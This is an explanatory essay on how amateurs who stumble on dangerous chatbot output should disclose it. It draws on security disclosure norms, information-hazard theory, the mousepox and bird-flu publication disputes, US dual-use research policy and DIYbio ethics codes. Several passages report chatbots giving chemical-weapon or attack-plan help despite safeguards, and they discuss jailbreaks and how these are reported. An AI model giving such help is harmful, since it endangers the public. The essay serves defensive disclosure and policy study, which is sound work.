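# Disclosure norms for amateurs who discover dangerous AI capabilities by accident

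## Who accidental discoverers are and what choices they face

Disclosure norms are the rules and customs for what to do after discovering something dangerous: whom to tell, in what order, in how much detail, and how long to wait before publishing. Computer security specialists have argued over theirs for decades, and biologists have their own. Most of these norms assume that the person reporting is a professional with an employer, a field and a rough idea of whom to contact.

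That assumption holds less well for general-purpose AI systems. In *FLARE-AI*, a paper on a shared form for reporting AI problems, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put the number of users in the billions and point out that developers cannot find every critical fault themselves, especially in uses they did not anticipate. Some of the people who encounter these faults are amateur discoverers, people who find a hazard without a relevant professional post, institutional backing or oversight body. The most serious hazard they can find is a misuse pathway, a way an AI system could help someone cause serious harm.

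In this invented, composite example, a retired teacher who makes pottery asks a chatbot which old glaze ingredients she can safely keep in her shed. The conversation wanders over an evening, and the chatbot eventually produces what looks like working help towards a chemical weapon. She did not ask for it or use a trick to get it. She knows school chemistry at best, so she cannot tell whether the text is right, and she does not know whether anyone else has seen anything like it.

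### What she may have found

She may have found a flaw in one product's safeguards. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw broadly, as any behaviour of an AI system that breaks a stated or implied safety or security policy. Here the chatbot gave help that its developer meant it to refuse. If the same input works again, it amounts to a jailbreak (an input that gets an AI model to give such help), whether or not she intended one. The safety researchers Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. Google is less hopeful and describes such fixes as long-term work across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Either way, a private report is worth making, because a good patch leaves an attacker with little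 use for the jailbreak.

The discoverer may instead have found a capability that many models share. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, released *Artificial Intelligence*, on covert tests in which common AI platforms produced viable attack plans. The investigators posed as ordinary users and got help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to Meyer (2026) in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*. Each company can tighten its own filters, but if four rivals' products all give such help, a fifth probably will too. Open-weight models make the problem worse because anyone can download their trained parameters and keep an old copy indefinitely. Remedies for a shared capability are slow and need most of the industry to take part. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT who has consulted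 for Anthropic and OpenAI, wants companies to censor a wider range of biological information and share it only with approved users, according to *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, a New York Times article reproduced by the MIT Media Lab.

When one jailbreak works on several companies' models, it is harder to distinguish a flaw from a shared capability. Each company can patch its own product, but somebody has to tell each of them. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a responsible finder might want to notify a dozen organisations and could spend a day or more filling in their forms.

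She may instead have found a dangerous idea that does not depend on any model, such as a way of misusing an ordinary product that hardly anyone had thought of. A developer can make its chatbot refuse to discuss the idea, but the misuse would still work. Defence then has to come from outside software, through controls on materials or medical preparation, and reporting the idea to the chatbot company does little except increase the number of people who know about it.

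Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, builds much of this difference into its rules. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (August 2026 version), Transluce generally warns developers in advance about severe weaknesses that have a specific, feasible technical fix, and it generally publishes within 60 days of the warning. It may withhold details that would mainly help malicious actors, especially where nobody can feasibly patch the system, as with open-weight models. Transluce has staff who can work out which situation they are in, but the potter can't tell from the text on the screen, because it looks the same in every case.

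### Information hazards

This kind of danger is usually called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. In the potter's case, if the chatbot's recipe is nonsense, it might still injure somebody who tries it, but it is not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense because the information must be true. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* adds that the definition requires only a risk of harm, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe.

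Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard lies in specifics, and his examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without details. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and demonstrating that something is possible can encourage others to repeat it. An attention hazard can arise even when everything is already public, because someone who wants to do harm must search a huge range of possible methods, and publicity narrows that search. Bostrom's example is a public debate so focused on defence against viral attacks that it suggests to an adversary that viruses are the promising place to look.

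A single chat can create all of these hazards. The potter's transcript is a data hazard if the instructions work. A one-line summary of the method may be an idea hazard. A popular post saying that a particular chatbot helps with a particular class of weapon can be an attention hazard even if she has removed every technical detail. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the effort infers that the secret is valuable. He cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. An amateur who announces online that she has found something too terrible to describe risks the same effect.

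### Whom to tell, and how much

Computer security has two main ways of making a flaw public. In full disclosure, the finder publishes all the details at once, without waiting for a fix. The details typically include working attack code, and some finders never warn the vendor, according to *Disclosure Choices*, guidance from CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that handles reports of software weaknesses. In coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, then tells the public after a fix or an agreed period, called an embargo. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* says that the finder and vendor negotiate the timing, sometimes through a third party. Users of this procedure worked out its steps and limits for ordinary software. A finder can also practise limited disclosure, which means telling the public enough to protect itself but withholding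 the technical details.

The potter has more choices than these terms suggest, and she can take several of them in turn.

- Say nothing. This gives attackers no help, and some finders choose it in the hope that nobody malicious will come across the same thing. The hazard also stays where it was. "Anything where there isn't an expert warning them, they can't fix," Esvelt said of the developers.

- Report privately to the developer. This is the natural route for a flaw in one product. OpenAI (2026) opened a public bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports on the developer's terms, for abuse and safety problems that do not count as security vulnerabilities. Many other companies have no door to knock on. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found no disclosure channel at 96 of them. Among policies that took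 a position on AI flaws, only 27% treated jailbreaks as in scope. A report can also vanish. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to the safety address of Elon Musk's company xAI with redacted evidence that its model had given guidance on a chemical weapon, and he received only an automated reply.

- Go to a coordinator, a neutral body that passes a report to every affected developer and manages its publication. CERT/CC is the best known. Its experts review an AI flaw report and, if they think it warrants the effort, arrange disclosure with the companies concerned, as Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes. This suits a problem that several products share. The price is a wider circle of people who know, any of whom may leak.

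- Tell the government. Officials can reach people a potter cannot, which makes this a sensible choice for a dangerous idea that no company can patch. She gives up control over what happens next, though, and may have to explain why she has a weapon recipe on her laptop. Bostrom's term for this is a knowing-too-much hazard: holding the information makes its holder a potential target.

- Ask a trusted expert. A chemist might see in a minute that the text is worthless, or know exactly whom to call. The expert may also be indiscreet, or may never answer. Describing the problem in general terms before sending any of the text keeps that risk down.

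- Go to the press. Esvelt did this, as another printing of the same article, The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), recounts. He shared chats from three companies' products and kept back others that he thought too dangerous, while a scientist in the Midwest asked for anonymity. Publicity puts pressure on companies. It also creates an attention hazard, and choosing which transcripts a reporter may safely see takes the kind of expertise the potter lacks.

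- Publish it herself. Zhu and colleagues observe that many jailbreaks end up on social media, partly because people cannot find a better place for them. Of all the options this is the quickest, and the only one she can never take back.

An accidental discoverer has a reason to report privately first. She can still post publicly a month later, but she can't make the details private again once she has posted them.

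### What an amateur lacks

A professional in the potter's place would first check the answer. Esvelt once followed a chatbot's biological instructions far enough to pack the unassembled parts in test tubes, and a colleague carried the box into a White House meeting on biological risks. An amateur should not attempt this, and even checking with more chatbot questions has drawbacks. To learn whether the answer was a fluke, or whether other chatbots give it too, the potter would have to ask for weapons help on purpose, which would make her look much like a criminal to the developer. OpenAI suspended accounts after hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting.

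She also lacks contacts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave work in AI safety, and even they needed personal acquaintances inside the companies to get findings noticed. Longpre and colleagues met many AI researchers who did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes. A stranger who writes to an expert also faces what Bostrom calls the signalling hazard. Serious academics may avoid subjects that attract cranks for fear of looking like cranks themselves, so they may ignore an unsolicited email about a chatbot and a superweapon.

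She also has little legal protection. Many security programmes offer safe harbour, a promise not to sue, ban or prosecute people who test systems in good faith and follow stated rules. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners recommend it in CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), with sample wording that covers people who try to comply with the company's policy during their research. Someone who stumbled on a flaw while asking about glazes was not doing research and had probably never seen the policy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that probing further breaks most developers' terms of use, and safe harbour may not apply where a company excludes jailbreaks from its security programme. Reporting anonymously would help, but only 3 of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed allow it.

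Amateurs' lack of colleagues may matter most. A university biologist can take a worrying result to a safety committee, and Transluce wrote down its exceptions in advance. The potter decides alone, perhaps frightened or thrilled, with nobody to tell her that the recipe is already in textbooks or that she must not post it. If many people separately make the same discovery, the one who worries least may decide for all of them, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

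Professional standing does not guarantee a good hearing. Gleave, who runs an organisation that tests models for several developers before release, reports that the developers listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable and promise nothing. The potter has the advantage of not having signed a confidentiality agreement.

### Openness and restraint

The main argument for openness comes from computer security. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2007) argues that secrecy rests on two false assumptions: that attackers will not find a weakness by themselves, and that companies will spend money fixing a weakness nobody knows about. A software flaw hurts users much more than it hurts the vendor, so the vendor treats it as a publicity problem and acts when the publicity gets bad enough. According to Schneier,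 researchers first sent companies the details in private, and the companies ignored them or threatened to sue. Researchers then announced that flaws existed without giving details, and companies called the flaws theoretical. Companies fixed the flaws when researchers published everything. He thinks that giving vendors time to fix a flaw before publication works only as long as researchers can still threaten full disclosure.

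Defenders also learn from openness. CERT/CC notes that full details allow other people to reproduce and confirm a finding, which an amateur cannot do alone. Much of this also applies to AI. The victims of a weapon built with a chatbot's help would be strangers to the company that made the chatbot, and the automated reply Barton-Cooper got resembles the responses Schneier describes in his history.

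The main argument for restraint is that publication helps attackers immediately and permanently, while a defence may take years or never arrive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to be far more open, but they still hold that nobody can safely post a powerful jailbreak on social media, since bad actors could use it to extract dangerous information before the developer patches the model. Schneier acknowledges that attackers learn of a published flaw at the same time as everyone else, but thinks the benefits of publishing usually far outweigh this. However, he is writing about software, where a vendor can issue a patch and customers can protect themselves by installing it. People can't protect themselves that way from a chatbot someone else is using. Embarrassing one company also achieves less when many models share a capability, and it isn't an option when the hazard is an idea, because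 no company is responsible for fixing it.

Defenders of openness can answer that the potter need only disclose that she got a recipe, not the recipe itself, and that voters and legislators cannot judge the safeguards if everyone who sees them fail keeps quiet. Defenders of restraint can reply that the bare fact is enough to create the attention hazard. Much depends on how soon somebody malicious would have found the same thing unaided. CISA and its partners caution that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may make the discovery independently. It is harder to say how often silence works. CERT/CC admits that data on its outcomes are hard to find, because outsiders cannot see a weakness that its finder never disclosed.

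## The mousepox experiment and the oversight of dangerous biology

Biologists argued about openness in 2001, after a research team in Canberra trying to make mice infertile produced a deadlier mousepox virus. The team members were professionals overseen by committees, not amateurs. But they found the hazard by accident and, like the potter, had to decide how serious it was, whom to tell and how much to publish. Much of the American system for overseeing dangerous biology developed in the years after their paper.

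### A pest-control project

In *Cutting edge*, Bob Seamark (2001) wrote that his research centre wanted a virus that would spread among Australia's wild mice and sterilise them without killing them. Some mice resist such viruses. Ron Jackson of CSIRO, the national science agency, and Ian Ramshaw of the Australian National University were using mousepox, a laboratory virus related to smallpox, to study this resistance when a version they had modified killed mice that should have survived it.

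All ten mice in the test group died, as did more than 60% of the mice already vaccinated against mousepox, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*. A later ethics paper, *Dual-use decision making*, instead reports that every vaccinated mouse died, along with 60% of the genetically resistant ones. The Federation's numbers are probably more reliable because it drew on Jackson's own explanations, though ten mice is a small group. The vaccine's failure caused most of the alarm, because vaccination is the main defence against smallpox and a similar change to the human virus might defeat it too, although nobody had shown that it would.

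CSIRO's own biosafety committee and a government body that approved genetic work had both reviewed the project beforehand. The researchers had told them that the virus might kill the mice, but that this was unlikely because earlier test mice had resisted mousepox. As Jackson remembers it, neither body raised anything beyond routine containment. This is discouraging for advance review, since the applicants had written down something close to what happened.

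### Whom the team told, and why it published

Jackson and Ramshaw first consulted scientific colleagues in Australia. They also consulted two leading smallpox experts: Donald Henderson, who had directed the campaign that eradicated the disease, and Frank Fenner, who had chaired the commission that certified its eradication. The Federation of American Scientists reports that both men understood what the result meant for biological defence but saw no reason to suppress it. The head of CSIRO contacted the Australian government, which did not object because it found no breach of the treaty banning biological weapons. The work passed this test easily because the treaty forbids agents that have no peaceful or defensive justification, and pest control is a peaceful purpose.

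The government also had a better reason. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, officials worried that another group might make the same sort of change to a contagious virus without realising what could follow. The researchers also told the Department of Defence before submitting the paper, according to a January 2001 news story preserved by GMWatch as *Killer virus sparks bioweapon fears*.

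According to the blog emptywheel, the team showed its results on a poster at a meeting in Montpellier in September 2000. The paper by Jackson, Ramsay and colleagues came out in the *Journal of Virology* five months later. Security researchers often hold back a finding while a vendor works on a fix, but here no vendor was working on one.

Jackson said he published to warn the public that the technology existed and to make other scientists careful, because making a dangerous organism was not difficult. Seamark called the policy "total disclosure" and combined the paper with a public awareness campaign. He expected the policy to anger some scientists, worry the centre's sponsors and worsen the dispute over genetically modified organisms. He thought the choice was right but said it was too early to be sure.

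### Did publication help the wrong people?

The story reached the public after Ramshaw mentioned the coming paper and its implications for smallpox vaccine in a *New Scientist* interview about something else. The magazine prepared an article to coincide with publication, and Jackson thought it sensationalised the work. According to the Federation of American Scientists, some scientists accused the team of giving terrorists a roadmap for overcoming the vaccine. Henderson had seen no reason to suppress the result, but in the magazine's article, *Killer virus*, he said that open journals regularly published what amounted to blueprints for more harmful microbes, and that he could not see how anyone would deal with the problem. Press interest rose again that October, when someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists. The letters infected 22 people, five of whom died.

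Jackson replied to critics that the finding was not very new. Four earlier papers had reported a similar effect in a related virus, and the same journal had printed comparable work in 1996 and 1998 without trouble. This is a good answer to the charge that the team published a recipe, because a competent virologist could already have put the pieces together. It is a weaker answer to the charge that the team drew attention to the idea, because few people outside the field had read those four papers and none had come with a magazine story about smallpox. In Bostrom's terms, the experiment posed a fairly small data hazard but a large attention hazard, and the press coverage probably contributed more to the attention hazard than the journal did.

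Publishing was probably the right decision. Nobody could fix the hazard, related results were already in print, and other teams doing similar work needed the warning. There is no public record of anyone using the result in an attack, but that is weak evidence, since nobody knows who read the paper and gave up. The team could have handled the announcement better, and the pest-control project suffered as a result. According to the Federation of American Scientists, CSIRO stopped making its staff available for interviews and eventually ended the mouse research before it was complete, its original purpose completely overshadowed.

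### The Fink report and the bird flu papers

In 2004 the US National Research Council published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who chaired the committee. Imperiale and Casadevall trace the phrase "dual use dilemma" to this report in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (2015). Dual-use research is done for good ends, but its results could also be used to do harm. The committee listed seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed before they began, including any that would make a vaccine ineffective, and proposed a national advisory board. The government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) the same year. The board could advise the government, scientists and journals, but it could not issue orders.

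The board's hardest case came in late 2011. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu, which rarely passes between people, so that it spread through the air between ferrets, and had submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and data that would let someone repeat the work. The Scientist's *Federal biosecurity panel speaks* describes a joint comment in which more than 20 members defended the decision. They believed that full publication could help terrorists obtain dangerous strains, and that the harm exceeded the benefit.

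The board also wanted the complete papers to be available to health officials and researchers who needed them. No system for this existed, and freedom of information and export control laws complicated officials' attempts to design one, as did the question of who would vet the readers. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay.

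The board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Fouchier had made clear that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died, contrary to what many readers of the early reports had assumed. The board concluded that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and that knowing the mutations might help health agencies watch for dangerous strains in birds. Redaction was also harder to justify because there was no workable way to restrict access. *A recipe for disaster?* (Skett, 2012) reported that *Nature* published in May, after a Senate hearing in April, to the dismay of several official bodies. *Science* followed in June.

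It is hard to tell from this whether redaction could have worked, because it came so late. Both teams had already finished their experiments, and Fouchier had described his at a conference in Malta. The mousepox team had presented its poster months before the public argument began. By the time a manuscript reaches a biosecurity board, many people usually know what is in it.

### Four policies and an executive order

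The US government issued its first general policy on dual-use research on 29 March 2012, while the NSABB was meeting. The policy told federal agencies to review the research they funded, and a 2014 policy added duties for universities. Both applied to seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed pathogens and toxins. Mousepox was not on the list, so neither policy would have required a review of the experiment that had started much of the discussion. Imperiale and Casadevall, who both served on the board, concluded in 2015 that the idea of dual use had failed to identify clearly which research needed extra scrutiny.

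Officials added separate guidance on potential pandemic pathogens in 2017, and in 2024 they combined all of this into one broader policy, due to start on 6 May 2025. Universities were especially keen to see how the National Institutes of Health (NIH) would apply it because NIH funded most of the research the policy covered, according to an article from COGR, an association of research universities.

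The day before the 2024 policy was due to start, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement within 120 days, but the replacement took more than 14 months. NIH withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy. Universities had already drawn up plans to follow it, and by 9 May no other agency had told them what to do instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. NIH also announced that it would stop supporting "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous, in certain foreign countries and would suspend it elsewhere, according to the University of Maine's *Research compliance*.

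### The rules in late 2026

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) sets the current rules and replaces the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 policies. Federal agencies may no longer fund research that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, and defeating an immunisation. Research that only might lead to one of these outcomes counts as "potential" gain-of-function work, and agencies can fund it after a special review.

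According to Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, the main change is that the policy focuses on the possible consequences of research instead of a limited list of pathogens. A federally funded mousepox experiment would probably fall under the policy today. The government counts information hazards among the consequences that can make research dangerous. But dropping the list also makes the policy vaguer. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the wording will confuse people about what the government will support.

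The policy is in force, but the review bodies and guidance it requires would not all be in place by early December even if every deadline were met. The government gave agencies 90 days, until 18 October, to create a national review body. Funding agencies had 120 days, until 17 November, to issue detailed guidance, although another passage of the policy allows 180. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. NIH told scientists in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it had flagged would stay paused until both the guidance and the national review body existed. They were still paused in early September, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

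A separate set of laboratory safety rules, the NIH Guidelines, covers research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. These rules still apply, but NIH published a draft replacement in August and took comments until 19 October. NIH (2026) describes both as a condition of award, so they bind institutions that take NIH funding.

### How review works for a funded scientist

Once everything is running, a university virologist who wants a federal grant will go through these steps.

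1. She checks her own proposal. Before applying, she compares it with the seven outcomes and states in writing whether it meets either definition. She has to consider informational risks as well as biological and physical ones.

2. Her university checks it. If the work may qualify, she and a review committee write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. The committee has at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. A designated official at the university also certifies the application, under penalty of law.

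3. The funding agency looks for anything they missed. The national review body can also audit up to a quarter of the statements from scientists who answered "no".

4. If the agency wants to fund a potentially dangerous project, the scientist and her committee write a full assessment and a plan for keeping the work from crossing into the forbidden category. The national body, whose members' fields range from microbiology to ethics and law enforcement, then has about 90 days to make a recommendation. It can be quicker in an emergency.

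5. After the money arrives, the committee checks at least once a year that she is following the plan.

6. If she gets a surprise, and her research may now meet the definition of dangerous work, she must stop immediately. She has 24 hours to tell the university's contact person, the committee and the agency. Failing to recognise and report it can end her funding and bar her from federal life-sciences money for up to five years.

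7. When she publishes, she describes her precautions in the cover letter if the journal asks for this. The government suggests that editors consider a stricter review than usual, but does not require one.

The sixth step is the one Jackson and Ramshaw would have needed. It depends on scientists recognising the danger, and universities must train their researchers every year to do so. The policy regulates publication much more lightly, which is odd because both of the big disputes were about publication. A scientist's plan can include warning a journal before she submits, but otherwise the policy leaves most of the decision to editors.

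### Where the system stops

Nearly all of these duties apply only to people who have a grant or work for an employer that has one. An institution that takes federal life-sciences money must check all of its life-sciences research, including projects the government doesn't fund, and report the worrying ones to its main federal funder once a year. The government "strongly" encourages institutions that take no such money to do something similar but doesn't require it, and the stated penalty for refusing is that they may lose eligibility for federal money later. Officials acknowledge that stopping privately funded work altogether would take a new law.

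This gap already existed by 2018, when Michigan Public (2018) reported that a privately funded group had made horsepox, another relative of smallpox, and announced it only after the work was done, despite more than a decade of committees and rules. The company that funded the work saw a potential vaccine. Today, a company with no federal money would still be encouraged, but not required, to follow the policy. The policy's definition of a research institution includes sole proprietorships, but a person working alone could hardly assemble a committee of five.

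The United States had no overarching federal law on laboratory biosafety and biosecurity in August 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). But the federal rules on listed pathogens and toxins cover anyone who possesses them, funded or not, and making a biological weapon is a crime. These laws mostly concern materials and intentions, while the potter has only text she did not ask for.

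AI widens the gap a little. The government's funding ban excludes purely computational research, even when it designs new biological agents, unless it involves foreign countries or organisations on a list of concern. The rules apply once a scientist proposes to make what the computer designed. The White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, but this falls short of banning its use in hazardous projects, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). So a funded biologist who got a dangerous answer from a chatbot and went no further would probably not have broken the ban, and she would still have a committee and a contact person to phone. The potter has no duty to report under this policy, and no one is responsible for advising her.

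### What an individual can borrow

Amateur biologists have written their own rules, but someone who has just found a hazard can also adopt a few habits from the professional system.

- Stop, and tell someone soon. The 24-hour rule needs no committee. For the potter it means closing the chat without asking follow-up questions, and contacting one suitable person by the next day.

- Review before writing up. Both big disputes started after the results had begun to circulate. Before she drafts a report or a post, the potter can write herself a short note, leaving out the method, on what harm she fears, whether the information seems to be public already and who could do something about it. If she can't answer the last question, she isn't ready to publish.

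- Get a second opinion from someone who has no stake in the answer. Jackson and Ramshaw went to people who knew smallpox and did not work on their project. The potter can do the same, though she may have to try several people before one answers.

- Redact, and more heavily than seems necessary. The NSABB's first proposal, to publish the conclusion and withhold the method, is easy for one person to copy. Choosing which details are safe is much harder. A board of experts changed its mind about this within about three months, and a third of the voters still disagreed about one of the papers. An amateur should leave out all the technical content of a public post and let whoever receives her private report ask for it.

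Other parts of the system don't work for one person acting alone. Restricted access, which some research teams now use for hazardous data, needs someone to check who is asking, store the material securely and refuse some requests. The US government could not arrange it in time for two bird flu papers. An individual also can't make anyone else change an experiment or a product, or find out whether a hostile group is already pursuing the same idea, whereas the new national review body can get information from intelligence agencies.

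An institution can also take some of the pressure off its researchers. The head of CSIRO approached the government on the mousepox team's behalf, and when the publicity became too much, CSIRO could refuse further interviews for everyone involved. An amateur whose post goes viral has to deal with the reporters, the company and possibly the police alone.

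## The codes of ethics written by amateur biologists

Federal rules on dangerous research mostly apply to scientists with grants or employers. In 2011, some hobbyist biologists wrote two codes of ethics for themselves. Along with the codes, they came to have sources of help that the potter doesn't have, including an FBI agent to call and, for some years, a panel of safety experts who answered questions from strangers.

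### Who the amateurs are

Do-it-yourself biology, or DIYbio, developed in the 2000s as second-hand laboratory equipment and DNA sequencing became cheap. Jason Bobe and Mackenzie Cowell, who worked in genetic engineering circles, launched the website DIYbio.org and held evenings in bars where people extracted DNA from strawberries. Hobbyists soon pooled money to rent "community labs", which rely on volunteers, membership fees and paid classes. The first, Genspace, opened in Brooklyn, and BioCurious followed in Sunnyvale, California.

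*Seven Myths & Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013), a Wilson Center report, presents the first survey of the movement, which 359 people answered. Of those who said where they worked, 46% used a community lab, 35% a hackerspace (a shared workshop, often for electronics) and 26% their homes, with a good deal of overlap. Only 8% worked exclusively at home. Many were amateurs only in that nobody paid them for this work: 19% had a doctorate-level degree, and 28% did some of their experiments in a university, company or government laboratory.

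The amateurs' experiments were modest. About 45% had added a gene to bacteria in the previous two years, and 13% had synthesised a gene. Nearly all worked only with organisms that don't cause disease. Twelve out of 210 had worked one safety level higher, mostly with human cell lines.

These figures probably make the movement look slightly better than it is. The survey team recruited through the DIYbio message board, laboratory forums and community leaders, so people who work alone and avoid groups were the least likely to hear of the survey, and the true share of loners is presumably above 8%. Bobe also helped with the questions, and his organisation and the Wilson Center had jointly convened the meetings that produced the codes.

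The movement has grown since. Grushkin and colleagues counted at least 14 community labs in Europe and North America. *DIY biology a risk in the making*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives 64 labs worldwide, based on DIYbio.org's database, and more than 30 active groups. The growth has been uneven, and several British labs have closed since the British scene peaked around 2016.

### Two meetings in 2011

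Europeans from five countries met at the London School of Economics in May 2011, and members of six North American groups met in San Francisco in July, according to DIYbio.org's *Code of Ethics*. Neither gathering spent long on drafting. The agenda for the San Francisco meeting, in the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *DIYbio Continental Congress 2011* (2011), set aside the morning for talks and the afternoon for writing the code.

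*Draft DIYbio Code of Ethics from European Congress* has ten clauses, and *Draft DIYbio Code of Ethics from North American Congress* (2011) has seven. Most of the clauses are a single short sentence.

| Subject | North American code | European code |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Share ideas, knowledge and data | The same, plus results |
| Open access | Promote citizen science and wider access to biotechnology | Identical |
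| Education | Engage the public about biology and its possibilities | Teach the public about benefits and implications |
| Safety | "Adopt safe practices" | Identical |
| Peaceful purposes | Biotechnology "should" serve only peaceful purposes | Biotechnology "must" serve only peaceful purposes |
| Living things | Respect the environment | Respect humans and all living systems |
| Tinkering | Tinkering leads to insight, and insight to innovation | No clause |
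| Modesty | No clause | "Know you don't know everything" |
| Community | No clause | Listen to concerns and answer honestly |
| Responsibility | No clause | Recognise how complex living systems are, and our duty to them |
| Accountability | No clause | Answer for your actions and uphold the code |

The European code is the more cautious of the two, but it is also slightly more open because it adds results to the list of things to share. Both codes give equally little guidance on safety. Mehlman, Conlon and Pearlman (2023), in *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation*, complain that the whole safety directive is three words long and doesn't indicate which practices are safe. The codes don't define "peaceful" either.

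The German biohackers Rüdiger Trojok and Lisa Thalheim wanted stricter rules, with temporary bans on certain kinds of experiment, a register, and voluntary inspections of each other's labs. According to *Becoming biohackers* (Charisius, Friebe and Karberg, 2013), some people found the proposal too restrictive when the pair presented it in London in 2011, and Bobe preferred general principles like "do no harm". The bans would at least have forced biohackers to discuss which experiments they feared.

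Others objected to having a common code at all. Rough notes from an FBI meeting in July 2011, posted on diyhpl.us (2011), record a complaint that a few people had written the code in private for a movement that existed mainly on an online mailing list. The notes also list "group-level biosafety officers" among the principles under discussion. This would have given each group someone to consult, but the final text does not include it.

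### A dangerous result under the codes

Suppose a member of a community lab is working on something harmless and gets a result like the mousepox team's. She realizes that it could help someone make a vaccine fail, and she checks the codes for guidance.

The transparency clause favours publishing. The European version explicitly covers her results, and neither version has an exception. She has kept to the peaceful purposes clause because her project had a peaceful aim. Most readers would take "adopt safe practices" to mean lab precautions such as gloves and bleach, though it could stretch to cover what she publishes. The European clauses on modesty and responsibility give her a reason to pause and ask somebody, but the community clause commits her to answering questions honestly, which makes it harder to keep a method quiet.

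Neither code covers when to withhold a finding or whom to tell first, so an amateur who discovered something dangerous could post the full method online that same evening and remain in good standing.

The omission makes sense given what people feared in 2011. Newspapers were writing about secret laboratories in closets, and the natural response was openness. Grushkin and colleagues treat openness as a safety measure because other members can see what someone is doing and object. In their survey, 73% of respondents leaned towards sharing their work and 6% towards privacy. Such openness is good protection against a careless or malicious person in the lab, but not against information that is itself dangerous, which few hobbyists at the time could have produced.

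Nobody has formally revised the 2011 codes, but later documents went slightly further. In 2019 the Global Community Bio Summit, an annual gathering that started at MIT, adopted *Community Ethics*, a document written as questions. One question is how to support openness while staying mindful of its risks. This is the right question, but an amateur with a frightening result needs at least the beginning of an answer.

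Some amateurs would have rejected any limit. *Biopunk Manifesto*, which Meredith Patterson delivered as a talk in 2010, asserts a right to direct one's own research. *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio* quotes the manifesto's dismissal of the precautionary principle as a "paternalistic attempt to silence researchers". Patterson also wrote that biopunks take responsibility for their research and know it can affect other people, so the manifesto doesn't license recklessness, but it leaves the decision with the individual, as the codes do in practice.

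### The FBI comes to the meetings

Hobbyists had reasons to distrust the FBI. Mehlman and colleagues write that the bureau put amateur biology under surveillance after the September 2001 attacks, and that agents raided basement laboratories in 2004 and 2008. The best-known target was the artist Steven Kurtz. Zimmer (2009) recalls in *The Worry of Biohacking* that the authorities arrested and charged him over a DNA-copying machine and some harmless soil bacteria in his house.

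The approach changed around 2009, when Edward You, a biochemist who had joined the FBI, organised a conference in San Francisco where academics, companies and hobbyists met agents from their local offices. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Edward You Protected America From Bioterror*, he calls himself a "glorified matchmaker". Every FBI field office has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction, and he wanted each lab to know its own. The notes on diyhpl.us include advice from the 2011 meeting that hobbyists should call their coordinator and let the coordinator explain their lab to the local police and fire service, rather than go to a police station themselves.

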